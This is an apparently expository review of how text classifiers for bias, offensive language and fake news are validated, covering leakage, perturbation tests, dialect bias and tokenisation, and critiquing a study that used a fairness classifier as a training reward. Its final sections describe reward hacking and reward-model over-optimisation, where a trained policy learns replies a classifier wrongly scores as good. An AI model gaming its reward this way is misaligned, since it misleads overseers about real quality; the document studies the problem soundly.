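The classifiers with near-perfect validation scores scored close to chance on other datasets. The GPT-4 dataset is fairly similar to Deng and Ji's, as it contains 3,200 short machine-written texts in two categories. The podcast result shows that collections of human-written text can have the same problem.

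Volf and Simko also trained models on nine datasets at once and tested them on a tenth. More varied training data helped, but their two best models still had average F1 scores of only 64 and 66 on the dataset left out, compared with 85 and 75 on new texts from the datasets they had trained on.

One of these models, a larger version of DeBERTa, scored 96 on the GPT-4 statements without having trained on them. These statements are evidently easy to classify, even though a model trained only on them learns little that applies to other texts. A good score on an easy outside dataset is therefore weak evidence.

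### Recent results for bias and offensive language

Some bias classifiers transfer reasonably well. *HierBias* (2026) reports results for five existing models trained on BABE, a set of news sentences that experts labelled for bias, and tested on BASIL, another news dataset. Their F1 fell by 4 to 9 points, with the best model going from 0.83 to 0.74. The models ranked in the same order on both datasets, so choosing the model with the highest BABE score would also have given the best results on BASIL.

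BABE scores also seem to depend fairly little on shortcuts. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents debate whether each sentence was biased, without training them on BABE's labels. Their system scored 83.4% on BABE, within a point of the best trained classifier, although BABE could have been in the underlying models' training data.

Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) also used BABE as an outside test for UnBias-Plus, a toolkit that marks biased phrases and suggests neutral replacements. On 350 BABE samples, its two models found 85% and 71% of the biased words, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave them bias-reduction scores of 57.5% and 60.6%. Radwan and colleagues do not report the same measures on texts like their training data, so these results do not show how much performance dropped on texts from a different source. They recommend the toolkit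 as an aid to human reviewers, not as a final authority on neutrality.

The drop can be much larger for offensive language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the English dataset OLID and tested it on the English part of another dataset, MLMA. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. They also cite an earlier comparison of four English datasets in which drops ranged from 2 to 30 points.

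### What a drop can mean

A classifier can also score badly on a second dataset because the two datasets define their labels differently. Ren and colleagues attribute most of their drop in score to this. OLID's annotators concentrated on insults and profanity, whereas MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination. To make the labels comparable, Ren and colleagues treated every MLMA text as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a text labelled only "fearful" counted as offensive. A classifier that does not flag such a text may be applying OLID's definition correctly.

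Some datasets are also harder than others. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text whose F1 fell from 96.9 on one benchmark to 67.2 on a second. Detectors trained on the second benchmark did about equally well on both, which suggests that the second is harder.

Researchers can check whether a low score on another dataset reflects the difficulty of that dataset by training on it too. When Ren and colleagues added MLMA texts to the training data, their best score on English MLMA was still only 0.538. About 70% of the original gap remained, so most of it probably reflects how hard MLMA's labels are for this model to predict. Only 12% of the English texts count as inoffensive, which leaves the model few examples of that class to learn from. By contrast, *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports that models trained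 on general hate speech did much worse on misogyny. The same types of model did considerably better after training on some misogynistic examples, so difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

Training on the target labels cannot distinguish a shortcut from a difference in definition, because it would help with both. Having annotators relabel some of the target texts under the original guidelines would be more informative. If the classifier still does badly against the new labels, a difference in definition does not explain the errors. Most cross-dataset studies skip this step, so their results do not show how much of a drop in performance is due to the classifier.

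### Copies on both sides of the split

Leakage can also make a validation score too high. It happens when information about the held-out examples gets into the training data, most simply when the same text appears in both sets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news dataset on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

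Near-copies can cause the same problem and are harder to spot. Suppose a researcher makes one altered copy of each text by swapping in synonyms, then puts a random tenth of all the texts in the validation set. The other version of each validation text has a 90% chance of being in the training set. With two altered copies of each text, the chance that at least one other version is in the training set rises to 99%. A classifier can then label a validation text correctly by matching it to a version it memorized during training.

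To prevent leakage, researchers can split the data by group, so that all versions of a text go to the same side of the split. The groups should be based on what the texts have in common, such as the prompt, topic or source. For example, *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) merged outlets owned by the same company, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", before splitting articles by outlet. Leakage can also affect tests on a second dataset. Volf and Simko found that 80% of the articles in one of their datasets also appeared in another.

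Duplicates were a minor problem in the fake-news data. F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981 when Verma removed them along with two giveaways: a field giving each article's subject, and the name of the news agency Reuters, which appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. All the real articles came from Reuters and the fake ones from other publishers, so a classifier could still tell them apart by style. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words.

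An easy way to detect such problems is to test a baseline that uses only superficial features. On the original data, a classifier given the subject field but none of the text had a perfect F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles never shared a subject label. A low baseline score is less conclusive, since a shortcut can consist of many weak cues across a writer's whole style.

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the proportion of fake articles changed. With the original proportions restored, it was 0.943. DistilBERT, a small language model, had a higher validation F1 (0.9995) but transferred worse, scoring only 0.689 on the new subjects with the same correction. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, all the models were close to guessing. This is less surprising because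 LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, and it is often impossible to tell from wording alone whether a claim is true.

In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) were wary when a model distinguished propaganda from mainstream news with 99.7% accuracy, about the same as Deng and Ji's classifier. The propaganda came from only five websites and was mostly opinion pieces, while the mainstream articles included far more straight reporting, so the model could have been recognising the websites or the genre. Faye and colleagues therefore added tests in which the training and test articles came from different sources.

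### When language models write the examples

Language models also have recognisable styles. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites several studies that found linguistic differences between model-written and human-written text. Classifiers learn these differences. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) shows that one can tell from a trained classifier whether its training data came from a language model, and attributes this to patterns peculiar to such data.

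A shared style can inflate a validation score only if it is more common in either the "biased" or the "neutral" examples, for instance if only the neutral ones begin with a polite disclaimer.

Researchers can check for this by testing the classifier on texts by people or by other models. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports such a test for DeBERTa-v3 trained on synthetic hate speech. The classifier's F1 was 89.8% on a machine-written test set and 70.9% on a human-written one. The two sets define hate speech differently, so the writers' style may explain only part of the gap. The score of 70.9% also shows that a classifier can learn something from synthetic examples that applies to human writing.

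### From the validation set to Llama's replies

Deng and Ji validated their classifier on one kind of text and then used it to score another. If the validation texts came from the dataset they describe, these are the differences:

| | Validation texts | Replies scored during training |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude | Llama 3.1 |
| Origin of biased texts | Each prompt had a biased and a neutral response | Whatever Llama produced when answering |
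| Length | Not reported | At most 64 tokens, or about 50 words |
| Share that is biased | Probably about half | Unknown |
| Material judged | Annotators labelled the prompt and response together | The reward formula uses the reply alone |

Both sets consist of machine-written English text about similar subjects, and DeepSeek and ChatGPT supplied prompts for both, so the shift between them is probably smaller than the one from Congressional speeches to wikis. Poor performance on human writing would also matter less for this reward than for a general claim about measuring neutrality.

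It is not known whether the classifier was less accurate on Llama's replies. It is also not known whether leakage raised the validation score, because Deng and Ji do not say how they split the classifier's data or whether those data included their altered prompts. If several altered prompts kept the same response, a random split would have put near-copies with the same label in both the training and validation sets.

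The two categories may also differ in style. For example, if one chatbot often refused to write discriminatory responses, most of its texts would be neutral, and recognising its style would help the classifier predict the label. Deng and Ji do not report how many texts of each kind came from each chatbot. The 64-token limit could also cause errors by cutting off a reply before its discriminatory part or before a sentence that rejects a stereotype.

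If the classifier produced the reported fairness scores, it gave the original Llama an average of 0.74, so it did not treat every fluent chatbot reply as neutral, which would have been the worst case. But the average does not show whether the replies it scored lower were the discriminatory ones.

Deng and Ji could run two of the checks on data they already have. They could train the classifier on texts from DeepSeek and ChatGPT and test it on Claude's, keeping all versions of each prompt on one side of the split. They could also train a baseline that sees only a response's length, punctuation and first three words. If the baseline scored close to 99.67%, the validation score would be very weak evidence that the classifier detects discrimination.

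The most direct test would use Llama's own replies. Annotators could label a few hundred of them under the original guidelines, without seeing the classifier's scores, and Deng and Ji could then compare the labels with the scores. The sample would need to include replies from several stages of training, because the reward keeps changing how Llama writes.

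## Controlled changes of wording, dialect and tokenisation

Texts from a new source differ from the original ones in many ways, so poor performance on them rarely shows what the classifier got wrong. In a more controlled test, researchers change one thing in a text and compare the classifier's outputs before and after. They often need no new labels, because they choose the edit and know whether the output should change.

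A harmless remark stays harmless when the writer makes a typo, rephrases it, uses another dialect or names a different province, so its bias score should not change. The score should change when a small edit alters the meaning. For example, putting "It is unfair to say that" in front of an insult turns the sentence into a defence of the people insulted. A validation checklist from GESIS, a German social science institute, has separate steps for slight changes and meaningful ones. Researchers need both, because a classifier that gave every text the same score would pass the test for slight changes without detecting any insults.

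People who want to evade a filter may also change their wording deliberately, but these experiments mainly concern variation that occurs in ordinary writing.

### Typos, names and negation

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing such tests systematically. The user lists abilities a task requires, such as coping with typos or understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious label. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the model's output, such as replacing one place name with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

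Ribeiro and colleagues tested five classifiers that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Three were commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The other two were the language models BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, with accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on held-out reviews. The table shows the percentage of tests each classifier failed. In the first three rows, a failure means the predicted category changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

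| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negate a negative word ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negate at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

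About 18% of the held-out film reviews contained a negation. BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly but failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a classifier can probably get most of them right without working out what a "not" applies to. RoBERTa's overall accuracy was only 2.1 points higher than BERT's, but it failed 7.2% of the same tests.

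Some of BERT's failures may have occurred because it was trained on film reviews and tested on sentences about airlines. That explanation is weaker for the commercial products, whose makers list social media among their uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested sentences such as "I am a black woman". The commercial products always labelled them neutral. BERT always labelled them negative when they contained "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist", and positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight". BERT was trained only on positive and negative reviews, so errors on neutral sentences were inevitable, but that does not explain why its label depended on the group named. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such a simple test does not show that the commercial products are fair.

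Microsoft's team already had its own tests for negation and other known difficulties. In a session of about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team thought of roughly 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it had not known about.

### Small edits that reverse the label

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit held-out texts just enough to change the correct label. One negative film review called the premise "promising" and the gags "copious". The edited, positive version called the premise "perfect" and the gags "hilarious". The two versions share most of their vocabulary and style, so a classifier that relies on those features will tend to give both the same label.

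BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on 488 edited ones. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether a statement supports or opposes a claim fell from 90.3% to 85.7% on edited texts. People did almost as well on the edited texts as on the originals (for the reviews, 93.9% on edited texts and 94.3% on originals), so the edits had not made the task much harder. The two models' drops were the smallest among ten datasets covering quite different tasks, and the largest was about 26 points.

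Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of cases in which a model labels the original and every edited version correctly. For the film reviews it was 77.8%. If BERT's 93.8% accuracy also held for the reviews that the experts edited, this is about as low as consistency could be, which means that the errors on original reviews (6.2%) and on edited ones (15.8%) almost never fell on the same pair. In nearly every failure, BERT would then have given both versions the same label when they should have had opposite ones.

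For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so a researcher could produce 200 in a day or two. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that something is wrong, but a pass does not show that the classifier would handle all the edits that were not tested.

### Quoting and denying hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to hate speech in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short texts. They left out humour and other cases where people disagree about what counts as hateful. Five annotators labelled each text and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), so unclear labels cannot explain many of the classifiers' errors.

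They tested two versions of BERT, each trained on a different Twitter dataset, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classified correctly.

| Type of text | Correct label | BERT, dataset 1 | BERT, dataset 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hatred with two letters swapped | Hateful | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
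| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the open hatred but also nearly all the sentences that denied it. SiftNinja did well on the harmless texts only because it rarely labelled any text hateful.

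The two versions of BERT had almost the same macro-F1 on held-out tweets, 70.8 and 70.3, but quite different weaknesses. When Röttger and colleagues named different groups in otherwise identical sentences, the version trained on the first dataset correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. The other version did worst on sentences about disabled people, classifying 37.1% correctly.

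Neither score was near perfect, so these results do not show that a classifier with an F1 of 0.997 would fail in the same way. Deng and Ji's classifier might be good at recognising criticism of prejudice, because a chatbot's neutral answer to a prejudiced question probably often repeats the stereotype to reject it. Deng and Ji could test this by comparing the classifier's scores on a few hundred pairs of sentences like "People from Henan are dishonest" and "It is unfair to say that people from Henan are dishonest".

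They would have to write those pairs themselves, because HateCheck covers immigrants and six other groups but not people from particular Chinese provinces. Researchers have also had to adapt the tests to new languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and omits slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) has between 22 and 27 tests for each of several languages used in Southeast Asia, and adapts them to local society in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

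### Dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for phrases in African American English with its scores for general American equivalents. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect do not consider either sentence toxic.

They also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and used a separate model to estimate each tweet's dialect.

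| Dialect of held-out tweets | Accuracy | Non-offensive tweets that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| All tweets | 91.4% | 17.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it was five times as likely to call a non-offensive tweet in that dialect offensive. Both can be true because annotators had labelled few of the tweets in that dialect non-offensive. If the classifier mislabelled 46.3% of those few but only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, at most one tweet in eight was non-offensive according to the annotators. A reader comparing only the accuracy for each dialect could therefore have wrongly concluded that the classifier was less likely to flag non-offensive tweets in African American English.

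The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, using the same tweets with three sets of instructions. Annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when given no further information, 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. The error rates in the table take the original labels as correct, so they may well understate how often the classifier misclassified harmless tweets in this dialect as offensive.

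Later work found the same pattern in other datasets and tools. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber in which classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all flagged African American English as abusive more often than Standard American English. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) examined Perspective and several other tools on tweets, YouTube data and spoken interviews, and found that most were still biased against African American English expressions.

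These studies differ in how well they isolate dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) built a benchmark from 10,000 tweets in each dialect, keeping only those that a dialect model had classified with more than 80% confidence. Real tweets are realistic, but the two groups may differ in subject as well as dialect. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning avoid this problem, but somebody has to write them and check that speakers of the dialect would say them.

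### Models with equal validation scores

The two versions of BERT in HateCheck were trained on different data, which could explain their different weaknesses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models can behave differently even with the same design and training data. They trained 100 versions of BERT for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

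One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all 100 versions had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. D'Amour and colleagues then tested the versions on sentences that mention someone by profession and contain enough clues to show who the pronoun refers to, so changing "he" to "she" should make no difference. They measured how much the change affected each version's answer and correlated this with the share of women in the profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

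Versions with higher accuracy did not rely noticeably more or less on gender (the rank correlation was 0.08), so picking the version with the best validation score would have done almost nothing to avoid the stereotype. This also means a model can be accurate without relying on the stereotype, and researchers can use tests like this one to choose among equally accurate versions.

A validation score is sometimes more informative than this. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 100 accuracies on ordinary test data again fell within about one point of each other. Their rank correlation was about 0.4 with accuracy on misspelled sentences, but only 0.07 with accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test, where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

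These results apply to each trained model separately, so a team that retrains its classifier has to repeat the tests. Deng and Ji could train ten copies of their classifier with different seeds and score the same Llama replies with each. If all ten had an F1 near 0.997 but disagreed about the replies, Deng and Ji could not tell from F1 which copy to trust.

### How a tokeniser splits a text

Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds this vocabulary from a large collection of texts. It starts with single bytes, which for English are roughly letters. It then joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, common words become single tokens,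 while rarer words are split into several.

*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives examples of how spelling, dialect and the tokeniser's vocabulary affect the way words are split. "Doing" may be one token while "doin" becomes "do" and "in". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the typo "teh" became "te" and "h", and the British word "jumper" became "j" and "umper", but both were single tokens with a vocabulary of 64,000. "Queer" was a single token when the vocabulary came from Twitter, but three when it came from medical abstracts. Personal and place names that are rare in the collection split in the same way, so two sentences that differ only in the name of a province may reach a classifier as different numbers of tokens. The classifier can learn that "do" plus "in" means much the same as "doing", but it will usually have seen fewer examples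 of the unusual spelling.

To measure the effect, Wegmann and colleagues trained a separate BERT model with each tokeniser and tested it on four tasks that depend on meaning, such as recognising that two questions mean the same thing. They then repeated the tests after automatically adding typos or features of various English dialects. The table gives average scores for three vocabulary sizes.

| Vocabulary size | Original texts | With typos | With dialect features |
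|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |

Typos lowered the score of the model with the smallest vocabulary by 7 points and the scores of the others by 13 or 14. The smallest vocabulary has 500 tokens, mostly short fragments, so a swapped letter changes the token sequence less. The typos were heavy, with one question becoming "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?", and ordinary ones would do less damage.

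Dialect features lowered performance by only about 2 points. The tasks differed from Sap and colleagues', but this small drop suggests that the way tokenisers split dialect words is not the main reason toxicity classifiers rate them as more toxic. The labels and word associations in the training data are a more likely cause.

### Text that stops in the middle of a word

Researchers who evaluate language models often cut each output after a fixed number of tokens. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that the cut can fall inside a word and leave a fragment that triggers a toxicity classifier. For example, "assistance" could be cut to "ass". The paper also reports that 20 tokens, the length used in earlier work, can give too little context to judge whether a text is toxic.

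Welbl and colleagues repeated their automatic evaluation with longer samples and removed incomplete sentences from the end of each. The overall results were similar, so incomplete sentences had not caused their main findings. However, agreement between the classifier and human raters tended to improve with longer texts.

Deng and Ji stopped Llama's replies at 64 tokens and do not mention removing unfinished words or sentences before scoring. They could check whether the unfinished text affects the scores by scoring each reply that reached the limit both with and without its unfinished last sentence.

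### Rewording the instructions

Researchers can also make a classifier by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions (a prompt). The wording of the prompt affects what the classifier measures. Pita collects results on "authority", one of several moral concerns that researchers look for in texts. When one team asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each concern, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. When another team listed all the concerns and asked which applied, the model marked far too many comments as authority, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were correct.

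Those results come from different studies, so differences in the data may have contributed. Pita also describes a comparison on a single set of comments, where a language model marked authority 96% more often than human coders did, but 38% less often than the coders once the prompt included worked examples.

Rewording had little effect on "care", the concern that language models code best. People also find care easier to code than authority, and the best human annotator had an F1 of 0.87 for care and 0.67 for authority. Prompt wording may matter most for concepts that people find hard to code, though two concepts are too few to establish this. Models newer than GPT-4 may be less sensitive to wording, but a validation score for a prompted classifier is evidence only about the prompt that the researchers tested.

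### Reliability across wordings

If wording should not matter, researchers can estimate a classifier's reliability, in the strict sense of consistency, by writing several paraphrases of each text, checking that they mean the same, and scoring them all. Differences between paraphrases of one text then count as measurement error:

reliability = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between paraphrases)

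If the variance in scores between texts is 0.04 and the variance between paraphrases of one text is 0.01, the reliability of a score from a single wording is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. Averaging the scores of four wordings divides the paraphrase variance by four, which raises the reliability to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025) = 0.94.

A reliability of 0.80 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual texts. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the errors are roughly normal, two equally neutral replies would differ by 0.2 or more, such as 0.9 and 0.7, about 16% of the time because of wording alone. Averaging the scores of four wordings of each reply would reduce this to about 0.5%.

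Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ. GRPO compares four replies to the same prompt, which are probably more alike than replies to different prompts. If the variance between the four replies were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the reliability of a single wording would fall to 0.50.

The variance between texts was probably much higher on Deng and Ji's validation set. Loss grows as the probability given to the correct label falls, and their classifier's average loss there was only 0.0235, which suggests that most texts scored very close to 0 or 1. If half scored near 0 and half near 1, the variance between texts would be about 0.25, and the same paraphrase variance would give a reliability of 0.96. Texts this easy to separate provide little information about how steady the scores are for replies in between.

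Averaging over wordings would not remove a bias that affects all of them, such as a penalty on African American English.

Deng and Ji report no scores for reworded texts, so readers cannot calculate the classifier's reliability from the paper. They describe altering prompts but not replies, although the fairness reward scores only the reply. To support their claim about noise and tokenisation, they could take 300 of Llama's replies, make a small typo in each and count how often the predicted category changes. If it never changed, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1% for typos of that kind. They would also need to record how much the probability changes, because the reward uses the probability, not the category.

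## What happens when one classifier is both the training reward and the judge

In the experiments with typing errors, names and dialects, researchers chose which texts to try on a classifier. When the classifier's score is instead used as a training reward, a language model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including texts that the classifier scores too highly by mistake. Deng and Ji trained Llama 3.1 this way, and the same classifier most likely produced the fairness scores they report after training.

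### What a higher score shows

Under a fixed definition of neutrality, the average score of a model's replies has two parts:

average score = average neutrality + average error

The classifier's error is positive when it rates a reply as more neutral than it is. The score can rise because neutrality increases, the error increases, or both. Training uses only the score, so it does not distinguish between these causes. If one reply scores well relative to its group because it is neutral and another because the classifier overrates it, training makes both more likely.

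When the same classifier then scores the trained model, a higher average shows that the optimisation worked. It does not show that the replies became more neutral, because the average would also rise if the classifier overestimated their neutrality by more than before.

Testing on new prompts does not solve this. It would expose a model that had only memorised good replies to its training prompts, but not one that had learned a turn of phrase the classifier wrongly scores highly, because that phrase would raise its scores on new prompts too.

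Deng and Ji also kept the version of the model with the highest validation reward, which selects on the classifier's score a second time. In their literature review, they warn of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and they recommend adversarial testing to catch it early. They designed the reward's length term so that Llama could not raise it with superficial punctuation, but they describe no similar precaution for the fairness term.

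The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to reward models. It uses the term over-optimisation for cases where a policy has raised a proxy (a measure that stands in for the real goal) so far that the real goal suffers. How soon that happens depends largely on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

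### If the errors are random

Suppose the quality of replies, X, follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The proxy P adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². Measure both from their starting averages. The expected quality of a reply with proxy score *p* is then

E[X | P = *p*] = *p* × Cov(X, P) / Var(P) = *p* / (1 + s²)

The covariance is 1 because the error is unrelated to quality, and the variance of the proxy is 1 + s². If s² is 0.25 and selection raises the average proxy score by 2 points, quality rises by 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 points. The other 0.4 points of the increase are error.

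The share of the gain that is real, 1 / (1 + s²), equals the squared correlation between the proxy and quality. At a correlation of 0.95, 90% of the apparent gain is real, and at 0.7, 49% is. The relevant correlation is the one among replies to the same prompt, because those replies compete with each other. It can be much lower than the overall correlation, which also reflects differences between prompts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's overall agreement with the labels badly overstated how well it chose among four replies.

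Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless. The proxy overstates the improvement, but quality never falls as the proxy rises, so a researcher who only wants to know whether a model got better can still tell.

### If the errors are concentrated in a rare kind of text

Errors can do more damage when they cluster in texts that the starting policy seldom writes. To see how far a policy must move to reach them, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each reply *y* under the trained policy π with its probability under the starting policy π₀:

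KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) × ln[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on replies that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a classifier gives top scores to a certain kind of discriminatory reply, and one reply in 1,000 from the starting policy is of this kind. A validation set of 300 such replies would contain none of them 74% of the time. Even in an enormous validation set they would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose the trained policy writes nothing else, keeping the relative frequencies within that kind unchanged. Each of its replies is 1,000 times as likely as before, so the ratio in the formula is always 1,000, and

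KL = ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats

Researchers do study policies this far from the starting policy. Best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* replies, moves a policy by ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. That is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, both of which Gao and colleagues tested. A classifier could therefore be 99.9% accurate on the starting policy's replies and wrong about every reply from a policy within this range.

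The calculation shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. If the classifier gives nearly all neutral replies a score close to 1, the rare discriminatory replies it misclassifies as neutral can earn little extra reward, unless they also do better on some other part of the reward, such as relevance to a prejudiced question.

### Experiments with an artificial standard of truth

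Measuring real quality throughout training would take many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies by which one scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the pairs, and optimised a language model against each, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning.

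The gold score first rose and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-*n*, a simple curve described the gold score well. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence,

gain in gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

α describes the early improvement and β the damage from further optimisation. The gain peaks at *d* = α / 2β and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to the best of 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results up to the best of 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a related curve but rose and fell more slowly as KL divergence increased.

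Random, normally distributed errors cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the policy producing texts unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Validation loss probably helps in choosing between reward models. Larger reward models and those trained on more data withstood optimisation better, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand it equally well. But nobody could have told from the proxy's score when the gold score had peaked and started to fall.

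These experiments used GPT-3 models, and a model also supplied the ground truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later reported a similar decline in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the real gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 replies. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

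√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. The reason is fairly intuitive. M comparisons can mention at most 2M replies, so they cannot help anyone find a reply better than the best of those. Once K is much larger than the logarithm of M, moving the policy further brings more risk without more benefit.

The measured peaks fit the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were noise-free, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxies. Under either formula, adding data brings slow gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with full policy training.

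Current reward models still have systematic errors that a policy can exploit. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on pairs of replies in which people preferred one reply but stylistic features favored the other. The models chose the preferred reply in only 20% to 51% of pairs, and four did clearly worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues then edited one reward model to depend less on features such as length and confidence, and trained policies with the original and edited versions using GRPO, the same method as Deng and Ji. An independent evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5, found that replies from policies trained with the edited version had less padding and flattery and were of similar overall quality.

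### Detoxifying a language model

Welbl and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Deng and Ji's. They tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic and had people check the result. One method removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. Another filtered the model's output with a separate BERT classifier that had 96.8% accuracy on its validation set. This method generated up to four continuations of a prompt, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and otherwise kept the lowest-scoring one.

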